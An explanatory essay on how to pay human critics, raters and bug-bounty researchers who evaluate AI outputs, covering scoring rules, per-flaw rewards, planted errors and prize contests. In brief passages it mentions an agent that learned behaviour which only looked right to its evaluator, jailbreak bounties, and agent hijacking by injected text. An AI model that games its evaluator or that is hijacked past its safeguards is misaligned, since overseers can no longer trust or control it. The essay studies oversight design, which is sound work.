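# How to pay human critics who evaluate AI outputs

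## What do paid critics do, and what must their pay achieve?

Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems on tasks that a human cannot reliably judge unaided. Developers train AI models partly on human judgement. People compare or score a model's outputs, and the developer adjusts the model towards the outputs those people preferred. This works only if they can tell good work from bad. Irving, Christiano and Amodei pointed out in *AI safety via debate* (2018) that this kind of training can fail when a task is too complicated for a person to judge directly. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, expect the problem to spread as AI systems match or exceed human ability on a wide range of tasks.

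Most proposed remedies break a hard judgement into easier ones that people can still make. For example, two AI systems might argue opposite sides before a human, or an AI assistant might help the human look for mistakes. These arrangements still include people who need to be paid, and the payment rule affects what they look for, what they report and when.

Suppose a laboratory asks an AI model for a program that deletes old files from its storage. The program is several thousand lines long, and nobody at the laboratory can read all of it closely enough to be sure it is safe. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a similar case, in which a model writes code for human judges who cannot tell from reading it whether or how it will run.

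The laboratory is the buyer, which pays for the evaluation and sets the payment rule. It can hire critics to look for flaws in the program and report them, and answerers to supply evidence on a narrower question, such as what the program does when the network is down. A judge reads what the critics and answerers wrote and decides whether the program is safe to run. Raters have the lighter job of scoring the program or picking the better of two versions, and the buyer usually collects several raters' scores on the same item. In commercial practice, one contractor may do several of these jobs in a week.

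### The physicist and the layperson

In *Writeup*, an account of their team's work at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues imagine hiring a physicist to answer physics questions and basing the pay on how good the answers look to a layperson. They conclude that this would encourage lazy and incorrect answers.

One question from their experiments shows why. An ice cube with a large air bubble in it floats in water. Does the water level fall, stay the same or rise when the cube melts? It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and melts into that same weight. A physicist can explain this properly, but that takes some work and may leave a layperson unsure. She can also say that the bubble makes the cube take up more room than its meltwater will fill, so the level must fall. That explanation is wrong, but it is short and vivid and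 sounds like physics, and the layperson pays at least as much for it. Time spent making an answer sound right always earns the physicist something, but time spent getting it right earns her nothing unless the layperson can see the improvement. This does no harm on easy questions, where the right answer is also the one that sounds right. On questions the layperson cannot check, which are the reason for hiring a physicist, a wrong answer can sound better than the right one.

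Barnes and colleagues are interested in the physicist because she stands in for an AI system. If non-experts can find a rule that makes human experts helpful, developers may be able to train AI systems with a similar rule. Otherwise, using human approval to train an AI with superhuman expertise looks doubtful too. They cite an agent in a 3D simulator that learned the wrong behaviour because that behaviour looked right in the 2D video the evaluator saw.

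*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) measures how much better an agent scores by arguing for the true answer than by arguing for the false one. Suppose the judge would give the true answer a probability of 0.8 after hearing the agent argue for it, and the false answer 0.6 after hearing the agent argue for that. The difference on a logarithmic scale is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. If the difference is zero, the agent scores as well by lying as by being honest. One test condition is close to the physicist's contract, in that a judge reads a single argument and the agent's score is how far the judge believes it. This favoured the truth no more than scoring the agent on whether it agreed with what the judge thought beforehand. The experiment used 100 grade-school mathematics problems, with 2024 AI models as both agent and judge, so it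 is weak evidence about human experts, but the result is in the direction Barnes and colleagues expected.

The same paper warns buyers against judging a payment rule by its results. A judge who believes everything will get mostly correct answers as long as the experts happen to be honest, but this arrangement gives the experts no reason to be honest. The buyer will find that out only when a dishonest expert arrives.

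Mechanism design is economists' term for designing rules that lead self-interested people to produce a desired outcome. AISI says of using fallible human raters, "We think of this as a mechanism design problem". Its agenda lists eight sub-problems, including whether developers can get better training signals by weighting raters' judgements by their confidence, pooling several raters, letting them discuss a case first, giving them more time or lending them AI assistants. None of the eight concerns pay. AISI's companion agenda, *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, covers the incentives of AI agents. When economists and computer scientists worked out most of the theory of paying for information, they had question-and-answer sites, contests and prediction markets in mind, so applying it to human critics of AI outputs is an inference, and in places a shaky one.

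### Effort, honesty and timing

Pay has to make the critic work carefully, because a critic who skims the file-clearing program and finds nothing hands in the same report as one who read every line and found nothing. When Barnes and colleagues considered collecting judgements through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, they worried that workers there try to finish as fast as possible. More recently, Mercor, a San Francisco company that supplies contractors to AI laboratories, has caught some of them using AI to critique the AI, its spokeswoman says in Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*. AISI also notes that a person auditing AI actions will find it hard to keep paying attention when nearly all of them are fine.

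Pay also has to make the critic report what she believes, with the confidence she actually has. She might otherwise exaggerate a cosmetic flaw into a dangerous one, present a hunch as a certainty, or leave out a doubt that would make her look less expert. Honest errors are a separate problem. A payment rule can encourage effort and honesty, but it cannot supply knowledge that critics lack. AISI lists limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots among raters' problems, and money helps more with limited attention than with the others. When Barnes and colleagues switched to very smart and motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate, the judges still could not reliably pick the right answer.

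The timing of a warning also matters. If the laboratory must decide on Friday whether to run the program, a warning on Saturday is useless. A critic who notices something odd on Monday but doesn't report it until Friday afternoon also does harm, because another critic might have used it on Tuesday to find something worse.

These aims conflict in practice. In Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a contractor for a leading AI laboratory describes how the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over. This gets reports in sooner, but it also penalises critics who slow down to check a suspicious line, and the client presumably hired humans to do that kind of checking.

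### What the buyer learns and what the critics see

Which payment rules a buyer can use depends on whether it ever learns if the critic was right, and this can differ between two claims about the same program. The buyer can usually confirm a reported bug easily by setting up the conditions the critic describes on a test machine and checking what the program deletes. It can never confirm a report that the program is safe in this way. Months of running without problems raise confidence, but they don't establish what the program will do when something unusual goes wrong.

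Work outside software is often harder to check. A developer can test automatically whether code compiles and prints the expected output, but no objective test settles whether a financial analysis or advertising copy is good, as a reporter explains in 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the trade. AI companies therefore pay professionals to write long lists of criteria for good work. Paying people according to these criteria is more practical than waiting to find out how good the work really was, but it rewards good work only to the extent that the criteria describe it.

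It also matters whether critics can see one another's work. If they can read each report as it arrives, one critic can finish what another began, but critics can also copy one another or wait for someone else to do the hard part. If they report privately, the buyer gets independent opinions but may pay several times for the same bug.

Together, these two facts rule out many ways of paying critics. If the buyer will eventually learn the truth, they can pay critics for having been right. Otherwise, they can only compare reports with one another or ask a judge, and agreement between two reports is weak evidence that they are right if one critic read the other's before writing. Paying for what a report adds to earlier ones requires a record of the order in which they arrived, and it works best if later critics have read the earlier reports.

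### How buyers pay and select people now

AI developers get much of this labour through intermediaries such as Mercor, Surge AI, Outlier (owned by Scale AI) and Handshake, a former job site for college graduates. In *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*, Hornstein and Weinberg describe lawyers, doctors and PhD holders grading AI models' answers. They put Handshake's gross revenue from AI training at nearly $1 billion a year.

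Critics are usually paid by the hour. The rates below come from four sources. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) relays Bloomberg's reporting, and Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* is a Swedish survey of Mercor's listings. Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026) covers research by Julián Posada of Yale. Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary* gives an average that the company compiled from job sites.

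| Work | Hourly rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Civil rights attorney | up to $400 | PYMNTS |
| Condensed matter physicist | $170 | PYMNTS |
| Software engineer | up to $120 | PYMNTS |
| Doctor, through Mercor | $110–250 | Dagens PS |
| Lawyer, through Mercor | $60–150 | Dagens PS |
| US doctor, through Outlier | up to $180 | Infobae |
| AI trainer, US average | $31 | Mercor |
| Swahili work in Tanzania, through Outlier | up to $12.50 | Infobae |
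| Tagalog work in the Philippines, through Outlier | up to $7.50 | Infobae |

Except for the $31 average, these are advertised rates, and many are maximums. The average hourly rate Mercor claims rose from $86 in January (Fortune, 2026) to $111 by September (the Dagens PS survey). The company says it pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That is about $133 each, or a little over an hour's work a day at the September average, so the work can hardly be full-time for most of them.

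Workers can earn much less than the advertised rate. Infobae reports that a designer labelled videos at $21 an hour until the project ended, and that days later the same work returned under another name at $16. Dagens PS cites a Finnish broadcaster's finding that a firm advertised €26 an hour or more for Swedish-language labelling, while workers reported earning as little as €3. Scale AI and its co-defendants have agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims over unpaid wages and expenses in California, but deny breaking the law. A lawsuit in Texas accuses Mercor of deducting hours before paying workers.

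Companies select critics mostly before the work starts. Mercor applicants submit a form and do an interview with an AI system, and Mercor staff then review the result. Bianet reports that the company claims to accept 1 to 2% of applicants. Once hired, contractors must install time-tracking software. According to Sacra's investor research report *Mercor versus Scale and Surge*, Surge AI also checks the work itself by monitoring agreement among annotators and accuracy on gold-standard items, whose answers are already known.

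An hourly rate pays a critic the same whether she finds a dangerous bug or misses it. Under such a contract, she stays careful mainly because she fears losing the work, and the platforms reserve the power to end it. Outlier's terms, as Infobae quotes them, let it suspend payment during an investigation and close an account at once for any reason. Dagens PS mentions a worker who lost an account and $3,000 in unpaid work over an accusation of cheating that the worker rejects. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on US data workers by the Communications Workers of America (CWA), a trade union, lists unclear evaluation metrics among workers' grievances. A critic who doesn't know how the buyer measures her work will probably aim for whatever seems least likely to get her flagged. That could mean finishing on time and agreeing with the other raters, which may have little to do with finding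 flaws.

### Substitutes, complements and equilibrium

A buyer who pays critics for finding flaws has to decide what each report is worth, which depends on what other people have reported. Suppose the file-clearing program contains a bug that could wipe the laboratory's storage, and that hearing of it in time is worth $10,000. Two critics find it independently. The first report is worth $10,000, and the second adds nothing, or a little if the buyer was not sure whether to trust the first critic. The two reports are substitutes, meaning that each is worth less once the other is known.

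Now suppose that neither critic sees the whole bug. One notices that when the program cannot reach the central server, it continues with an empty list of files to keep. This looks harmless, since many programs handle a failed connection this way. The other notices that the program deletes every file missing from the list, as it is designed to do. Together, these facts mean that a network failure will erase everything. The pair is worth $10,000, but either fact alone is worth almost nothing. The facts are complements because each is worth more once the other is known.

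Two reports are substitutes if they are worth less to the buyer together than the sum of their separate values, and complements if they are worth more. Which they are depends on what the buyer already knows. For example, if the laboratory already knows about the empty list, two critics' reports of the deletion rule are substitutes.

Contributors also respond to each other, so a payment rule has to be judged by the behaviour they settle into under it. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each participant, from which nobody gains by departing alone. Say the buyer pays two raters $5 each whenever their verdicts on a program match. Half the programs are faulty, careful reading always reveals which, and reading takes effort that a rater values at $2. If both read carefully, they always match, and each is left with $3 after subtracting her effort. A rater who stops reading and approves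 everything will match half the time and average $2.50, so she does better to keep reading. Careful reading by both is therefore an equilibrium. Blind approval by both is also an equilibrium, and the raters prefer it because each gets the full $5 without the effort of reading, but their verdicts tell the buyer nothing. A rater who starts reading on her own spends $2 worth of effort and loses the $5 whenever she reports a fault.

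### Paying for a stated belief

A critic can often give only a probability, such as a 70% chance that a program has a serious bug. A proper scoring rule sets the payment for a stated probability so that her expected payment is highest when she states what she believes.

A payment rule can seem fair and still reward a critic for exaggerating her confidence. For example, if a critic states a probability r that there is a bug, the buyer could pay her $100 × r if there is one and $100 × (1 − r) if there isn't. Her pay then rises with the probability she gave to what happened. But a critic who believes the probability is 70% expects 0.7 × 100r + 0.3 × 100(1 − r) = 30 + 40r dollars, which is highest when she states 100%.

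The quadratic rule charges for the square of the error. The buyer pays $100 × (1 − (1 − r)²) if there is a bug and $100 × (1 − r²) if there is none. For the same critic the expected payments are:

| Stated probability of a bug | Simple rule | Quadratic rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $50 | $75 |
| 70% (her belief) | $58 | $79 |
| 90% | $66 | $75 |
| 100% | $70 | $70 |

If she states 70%, for instance, she has a 0.7 chance of $91 and a 0.3 chance of $51, which averages $79. The result holds for any belief p. If she states r, her expected payment is $100 × (1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²). She controls only the last term, which is zero when she states what she believes. Statisticians call the quadratic rule the Brier score. Sudhir and colleagues use it for their measurements because the logarithmic alternative can produce infinite scores.

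The quadratic rule also rewards effort. A critic who has not read the code and thinks a bug is as likely as not can state 50% and collect $75 whether or not the bug exists. If studying the code would leave her 90% sure of the answer, her expected payment rises to $91. She will therefore study it if the work costs her less than $16, and a buyer who needs more work can scale up all the payments. This calculation assumes that she cares only about her average earnings; someone who dislikes risk will state a probability closer to 50% than she believes. It also assumes that the buyer eventually finds out whether the bug exists. The payment can't be calculated until then, and a critic who expects the buyer never to find out has no financial reason to study the code.

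## What does a critic report when paid for each flaw found?

A buyer who wants a list of flaws rather than a probability might pay for each flaw reported. Suppose the laboratory hires a single critic to review its file-clearing program. It pays her a reward b for each flaw the judge accepts and deducts a penalty c for each one the judge rejects. She has noticed something odd in the code and has to decide whether to report it.

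Suppose a critic earns a reward b for each report the judge accepts and pays a penalty c for each one the judge rejects. If she thinks a report will be accepted with probability p, she expects to earn pb − (1 − p)c by filing it and nothing by keeping quiet, so filing is worthwhile when p > c/(b + c). With a reward of $30 and a penalty of $10, the threshold is 10/40, or 25%. She files a suspicion with a 40% chance of acceptance, which earns her $6 on average, but not one with a 10% chance, which would lose her $6 on average. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the penalty to the reward, so a reward of $300 and a penalty of $100 would also give 25%, although she would probably search harder.

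### Invented flaws

The threshold applies to the chance that the judge accepts the flaw, which can differ from the chance that the flaw exists. Suppose the judge cannot follow every report and accepts 30% of the flaws that the critic invents. Each invented flaw then earns the critic 0.3 × $30 − 0.7 × $10 = $2 on average. Inventing flaws is quick, especially with an AI model to write them up, and the contract doesn't limit how many the critic files. Fifty of them would earn her about $100 and leave the judge with fifty false reports to read.

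The buyer can stop this by raising the penalty above $12.86, the point at which an invented flaw earns nothing. But the critic also pays the penalty when the judge fails to recognise a real flaw. Say the judge accepts 80% of real flaws and 30% of everything else, whether the critic made it up or honestly suspected it. With the reward fixed at $30, her position is:

| Penalty | Acceptance chance needed | Average earnings from an invented flaw | How sure she must be that a flaw is real |
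|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 25% | $2 | no minimum |
| $20 | 40% | −$5 | 20% |
| $45 | 60% | −$22.50 | 60% |
| $120 | 80% | −$75 | she never gains |

At $120 she gains nothing even from reporting a flaw she is certain of, because the judge wrongly rejects one in five real flaws. The threshold must therefore lie between the rates at which the judge accepts invented and real flaws. If the judge accepts both equally often, as a layperson might with the physicist's explanations, no choice of b and c will make the critic report only real flaws. If nobody can confirm a flaw, the buyer needs another kind of payment.

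Within that range, the right threshold depends on what mistakes cost the buyer. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for this, written for an AI code reviewer built at OpenAI. The reviewer should comment only when the expected saving from a correct finding exceeds the cost of having a person check it plus the expected damage from a false alarm. A buyer could use the same formula to set a human critic's pay. If a real bug report saves $800, checking any report costs $50, and a false alarm does a further $200 of damage, then a report with probability p of being right is worth 800p − 50 − 200(1 − p) dollars. That is positive when p is above 25%. A reward of $30 and a penalty of $10 would give the critic the same threshold, provided that the judge accepts all the real flaws and nothing else.

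### Planted errors

A critic paid for each flaw found has less reason to look for flaws when they are rare. Suppose she is checking short programs, 2% of which are flawed. Careful reading catches 80% of the flaws, and each catch pays $50. Reading a program then earns her 0.02 × 0.8 × $50 = $0.80 on average. If she needs at least $5 to make reading a program worth the effort, she won't read any.

The buyer could raise the reward to $312.50 a catch, which would just cover her effort. Or it could check her work with planted errors, which are flaws it inserts on purpose. If it plants errors in a further 15% of the programs, 17% contain something to find. If the planted errors are as easy to catch as the natural ones, reading a program earns her an average of 0.17 × 0.8 × $50 = $6.80, or $1.80 more than it costs her.

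Planting errors gives the critic a steadier income but does not make the real flaws cheaper to find. The buyer has to cover $5 of effort per program either way, and careful reading of 1,000 programs turns up 16 real flaws, so each one costs at least $312.50 in pay. If a critic reads 50 programs at $312.50 a catch with no planted errors, she has a 45% chance of finding nothing and earning nothing. With the planted errors, that chance is below one in a thousand.

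Planting errors lets the buyer tell a careful critic from one who skims. The buyer knows where the planted errors are, so it needs no judge to confirm them. If 100 programs contain 15 planted errors, a careful reader should report about 12 of them, and someone who read nothing will report none except by luck. Surge AI uses gold-standard items to check annotators in much the same way. A buyer can also include programs it knows to be sound, to measure how often a critic raises false alarms.

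The planted errors account for $6.00 of the $6.80. If they look different from natural ones, a critic can learn to scan for them. Suppose a quick scan takes effort she values at $1 and still finds 80% of the planted errors. She then nets $5 a program, compared with $1.80 for reading carefully, and her record looks excellent although she may have missed every real flaw. The buyer also cannot plant a kind of error it has never thought of. It would struggle to plant errors that arise only when distant parts of a large program interact, and those may be the errors it most needs a human to find.

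### Misleading summaries and tampered code

OpenAI researchers have twice used planted errors to test whether AI-written critiques help people spot flaws. Neither experiment varied the critics' pay, so the results show which flaws critics find and which they invent under ordinary contracts, but give only indirect evidence of what paying for each flaw would do.

For *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked contractors, whom OpenAI paid by the hour, to write as many criticisms as they could of a summary of one aspect of a text. An AI model wrote some of the summaries. Contractors wrote the rest, some in good faith and some with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw, which they recorded. Half the critics worked alone, and half saw eight critiques written by the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore.

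Critics working alone found the planted flaw 27% of the time, and critics who had the model's critiques found it 45% of the time. On the model's own summaries, which had no planted flaws, unassisted critics found fault with 54% and assisted critics with 78%. The people who wrote the misleading summaries also judged whether each criticism of their summaries was valid. They accepted 73% of criticisms from unassisted critics and 71% from assisted critics, so the proportion of invalid criticisms hardly changed. But assisted critics wrote more criticisms overall. They averaged 0.96 valid criticisms per summary, compared with 0.62 for unassisted critics, which implies that invalid criticisms also rose, from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

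A catch rate of 80% looks optimistic given these results. If a critic catches only 27% of flaws, planting errors in 15% of programs raises her earnings to just $2.30 a program, which is still too little to get her to read the code. The writers had made the flaws hard to find, and OpenAI offered no bonus for finding them, so a critic who was offered one might catch more. Still, a buyer should measure the catch rate on its own material before setting a reward.

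Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) examined critiques of code instead of summaries. The researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review. To keep the bugs subtle, they asked the contractors to check that an AI critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. Other contractors from the same pool then reviewed the code. These reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. The researchers also trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to write critiques that contractors would rate highly. Raters compared four critiques of the same program without knowing who or what had written them. They scored whether each critique caught the known bug, missed anything severe, quibbled,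 or described a problem that did not exist.

CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers did. On bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the human ones in 63% of comparisons. McAleese and colleagues attribute the human reviewers' poor performance mainly to shorter reviews, then to unfamiliarity with particular code libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. Paying reviewers for each flaw might lead them to write longer reviews, but it wouldn't make them familiar with the libraries.

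McAleese and colleagues found that critiques which made more claims were more likely to catch the bug but also more likely to contain invented ones. To adjust this balance, they had the system generate 28 candidate critiques and choose the one with the highest total of predicted quality plus a bonus for each passage it criticised. That bonus is close to a payment per flaw with no penalty, and raising it produced critiques that were more thorough but contained more spurious claims. They did not know which setting would be best for training. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer, mostly because they deleted some of its comments. They still invented more than contractors working without it.

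The code experiment also gives evidence of what planted errors fail to test. The planted bugs were more severe than the natural ones, and human reviewers found them harder to catch. One version of CriticGPT, trained mostly on planted bugs, learned to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among them. A human critic paid mostly for finding planted errors would have reason to do the same, though this is an inference from a model's behaviour. Planted errors did help the raters, who agreed much more often about which critique was better when they knew of a specific bug.

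### AI reviewers since CriticGPT

Developers have long since replaced the models in both experiments, and CriticGPT saw only short pieces of code without the rest of the program. The reviewer that Trębacz and colleagues describe can search a whole codebase and run the code it is checking. OpenAI uses it on every code change its engineers propose, and by October 2025 it was also reviewing more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside the company. OpenAI's engineers change their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. This rate is only a rough guide to accuracy, since an engineer may ignore a correct comment or act on a wrong one.

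The team chose to miss some bugs in order to raise fewer false alarms, because engineers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. When automated checks help to train a code-writing model, the team accepts more false alarms in order to catch as many errors as possible. A buyer might likewise want a high penalty for false alarms when a critic's reports go straight to busy engineers, and a low one when the reports go through a second check first.

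False alarms remain common when AI systems check other AI systems' work. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tests AI overseers with and without a detailed record of the steps that the worker model took. The record reduced the share of flawed work they missed from 1.4% to zero, but raised the share of correct work they wrongly objected to from 39% to 60%. In 1,000 items, half of them flawed, that means 7 fewer misses and 105 more false alarms, so showing them the record is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 15 times as bad as a false alarm. Missing a bug that could wipe a laboratory's storage may well be that bad. Labelling each piece of evidence with the option it described cut false alarms by up to 32 percentage points, so a buyer can sometimes reduce false alarms by presenting the evidence better instead of penalizing critics.

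With tools like these available, a buyer has less reason to pay a person $50 for a bug that an automated reviewer would have flagged. Rewards make more sense for flaws that the automated review misses, but the buyer has the fewest examples of these to plant. Trębacz and colleagues had a similar problem. They tested their reviewer on issues that people had already confirmed, so the test could not show whether a new finding was right.

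### What bug bounties pay for

Companies have long paid by the flaw through bug bounties, which reward outside researchers for reporting security problems, usually according to severity. When OpenAI opened its security bounty in 2023, it offered from $200 for a minor finding to $20,000 for an exceptional one. It had rewarded 209 submissions by March 2025, when it raised the maximum to $100,000 (eWeek, *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max*).

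The best evidence on the effect of such increases comes from Google, which raised its rewards sharply in July 2024. The maximum for a flaw in its most sensitive systems went from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards for the least sensitive tier stayed the same. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compares the 18 months before the change with the six months from July. Confirmed bugs rose by about 13 a month, or 37%. A stricter test for a jump at the moment of the change was inconclusive for the total, but found one for the top tier, which gained three bugs a month. Google programmes that had not changed their rewards showed no significant change in bugs.

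Reports of exceptional quality rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month as the average payment for them rose from about $5,100 to $13,000. Reports increased by about 1.3% for each 1% increase in pay, with a wide margin of error (0.4 to 5.4). The response was weaker for bugs that Google's reviewers rated high or critical severity. Those rose from 9.9 to 15.3 a month, while the average payment more than tripled, from $2,292 to $7,558. These figures imply that monthly spending on such bugs rose from about $23,000 to $116,000, or roughly $17,000 for each additional bug. That is more than the average payment because Google also paid the higher rate for bugs that researchers would have reported anyway.

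The higher rewards did not bring in more newcomers, but a small group of those who joined after the change were unusually productive. Researchers already in the programme also contributed more of the top-tier bugs than before. This fits with *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty* (2023), in which three interviewees who specialised in severe bugs cared mainly about the largest rewards. Three others looked at the payments for minor and medium bugs because they thought they were unlikely to find a critical one. A buyer who puts all the money into the top reward may therefore lose people who expect to find only lesser bugs.

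Wang and colleagues counted only confirmed bugs, with duplicates removed, so their results do not show whether higher rewards also brought in more worthless reports. The threshold formula suggests that they would. Anthropic's security bounty policy of May 2026, for example, sets no fine for a rejected report, so c is zero and only the work of writing a doubtful report deters a researcher from filing it. If that work costs her $20 and the reward is $200, she files anything with more than a 10% chance of acceptance. If an AI tool cuts the cost to $1, she files anything above 0.5%. Wang and colleagues note that AI-written reports flooded bounty programmes in 2025, at times overwhelming the reviewers.

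Anthropic requires researchers to check every flaw themselves and supply a working demonstration, and it may close false reports from automated scanners or AI without payment. These rules make it almost impossible to get paid for an invented flaw, so the company can do without a penalty for false reports. They also exclude researchers who have good reason to suspect a flaw but cannot demonstrate it. OpenAI (2026) allows for the unpredictability of AI systems in its safety bounty. For one class of flaw, in which someone else's text hijacks a user's AI agent, researchers need only reproduce the behaviour at least half the time.

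### The first-reporter rule

When two researchers report the same flaw, Anthropic pays only for the first report that it can reproduce. It also pays a single bounty for all flaws that stem from the same underlying problem, so researchers have no reason to split one bug into several reports. Both rules make sense when a second report adds little to the first, but they also mean that a researcher can report a real flaw and not be paid. If she is 90% sure that a bug is real and thinks there is a 60% chance that someone has already reported it, her chance of payment is only 0.9 × 0.4, or 36%. This encourages her to report quickly and to avoid places where others are likely to have looked. Researchers who expect someone else to report first may not start looking at all.

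The rule is less suited to findings that are worth more together than apart. Neither of the two critics who each noticed half of the file-clearing bug could have demonstrated any damage alone. Anthropic accepts a report that chains several flaws together to show their effect, but one researcher has to find the whole chain.

*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, a 2016 study of bounty programmes, describes a variant in which the reward rises steadily until someone reports the bug. This would let a buyer learn what a bug costs to find without guessing at the start. The study points out that the opening reward and rate of increase are hard to set when the buyer does not know how much work the bug will take or how many people are looking.

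Severity pay and the first-reporter rule are both hard to apply when the flaw is in a model's behaviour. Much of the interest in such flaws is in jailbreaks, inputs that get a model past its safeguards. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains that the company left jailbreaks out of its programme partly because it is hard to say when two are the same, and so who reported one first. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that there was no agreed framework for describing a jailbreak's severity.

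Laboratories have mostly avoided this by offering fixed prizes for passing a defined test, which is often to find a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works for any request. The terms in the table come from HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) and an OpenAI announcement from July 2026.

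| Programme | Universal jailbreak | Other awards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's challenge | $20,000 to the first | $10,000 to the first to pass all eight levels with different jailbreaks |
| OpenAI, August 2025 | $25,000 to the first | $10,000 to the first team to answer all ten questions with several jailbreaks; smaller discretionary awards |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | $25,000 to the first | smaller discretionary awards |
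| OpenAI, July 2026 | $50,000 | smaller discretionary awards |

A fixed test means the buyer doesn't have to grade severity, and a prize for the first success means it doesn't have to compare one jailbreak with another. But most participants go unpaid, however much they try. In Anthropic's challenge, HackerOne counted 339 participants and more than 300,000 chat exchanges, and four teams shared $55,000, an average of about $162 per participant. The total was $25,000 more than the two advertised prizes, because Anthropic also rewarded a second team that passed every level with several jailbreaks and another whose jailbreak was only borderline universal. Participants could not have counted on the extra money when they decided how many hours to put in.

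## What happens when only the best contribution is paid?

Jailbreak prizes are winner-take-all, meaning the buyer pays only for the best contribution. The best can be the first to pass a test, as with jailbreaks, or the one a judge ranks highest. Either way, a critic's earnings depend on what the other critics do.

The rule is easy to explain, and the buyer knows in advance the most it will spend. It can also save a lot of judging. Suppose ten critics each report a flaw in the file-clearing program, and checking a report costs $200. A buyer that pays for every real flaw has to check all ten, at a cost of $2,000. If it instead offers one prize to the first critic who demonstrates that the program can wipe the storage, it can check the reports in order of arrival and stop at the first one that works. If the prize goes to the best report instead, the judge has to read them all, but picking the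 best is easier than deciding what each is worth. And if the laboratory only wants to know whether to run the program on Friday, one demonstration that it can wipe the storage is enough to decide.

### How much work a prize buys

Economists often study such prizes as Tullock contests, a model Gordon Tullock published in 1980. In the simplest version, each entrant's chance of winning equals her share of the total effort. If one critic puts in $300 worth of work and another puts in $100 worth, the first wins three times in four. The judge usually picks the harder worker but sometimes gets it wrong.

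Let V be the prize, x the dollar value of one critic's effort, and X the total for all the others. She expects to earn Vx/(x + X) − x. Another dollar's worth of effort raises her expected prize by about VX/(x + X)² dollars, so she keeps working until that falls to 1. If n equal critics all put in x, then X = (n − 1)x, which gives x = V(n − 1)/n² and a total of V(n − 1)/n. With two critics, each puts in effort worth a quarter of the prize, for a total of half. With ten, each puts in 9%, for a total of 90%.

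For a prize of $4,000 and critics who value their time at $75 an hour, the figures are:

| Critics | Work by each | Hours by each | Work by all | Average profit for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1,000 | 13.3 | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| 5 | $640 | 8.5 | $3,200 | $160 |
| 10 | $360 | 4.8 | $3,600 | $40 |

Opening the contest to ten critics instead of two gets the buyer 80% more work for the same prize, but each critic does only about a third as much. This helps the buyer if the work divides easily, for example because the critics read different parts of the program, but hurts if a flaw takes eight hours of continuous reading to understand, because all ten critics stop after about five hours. To get $1,000 worth of work from each of ten critics, the buyer would have to raise the prize to about $11,100.

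More entrants can still help when luck matters. *Crowdsourcing with All-Pay Auctions* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2014) summarises a model by Terwiesch and Xu in which extra entrants reduce everyone's effort, but a wider variety of attempts can make up for it on tasks that involve trial and error. It also cites a study of TopCoder, a site that runs programming contests, in which average quality fell with more competitors on the easier tasks and rose on the challenging ones. Searching for a jailbreak seems closer to trial and error than checking a program for a known type of bug, so a large number of entrants may be more useful for finding jailbreaks.

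The amount of work also depends on how well the judge can tell good reports from bad. Liu and colleagues give a more general formula, in which each entrant's output is raised to a power r. If r is 0, the winner is random and nobody has a reason to work. If r is 1, the result is the simple contest above. If r is 2 and there are two critics, each puts in $2,000 worth of work, so their combined work is worth as much as the whole prize. A buyer can therefore get more work for the same money by improving the judging. But this assumes that the judge responds to quality. If she responds to how convincing a report sounds, critics will compete on that instead. Debate raises the same concern, since two experts compete for one judge's verdict.

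If the best report always wins, however narrowly, the contest is an all-pay auction, in which every entrant does the work but only one gets the prize. The critics can't settle on a common level of effort, because if they all worked for five hours, one of them could work slightly longer and be sure of winning. In theory, they vary their effort unpredictably. In most of the laboratory studies that Liu and colleagues review, people at first put in more effort than the theory predicts, then cut back as they gain experience, so the effort a buyer sees in a first contest may not last.

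### Entry fees and second prizes

These calculations assume a fixed number of critics, but a critic who thinks she has little chance of winning may not take part, since even understanding the task takes time. Ghosh and McAfee (2012), in *Crowdsourcing with Endogenous Entry*, modelled people deciding both whether to enter and how good a contribution to make. They found that using part of the winner's prize to pay everyone for taking part does not improve the expected quality of the best contribution, although it may improve the average. Charging entrants a small fee and adding it to the winner's prize can improve the best contribution.

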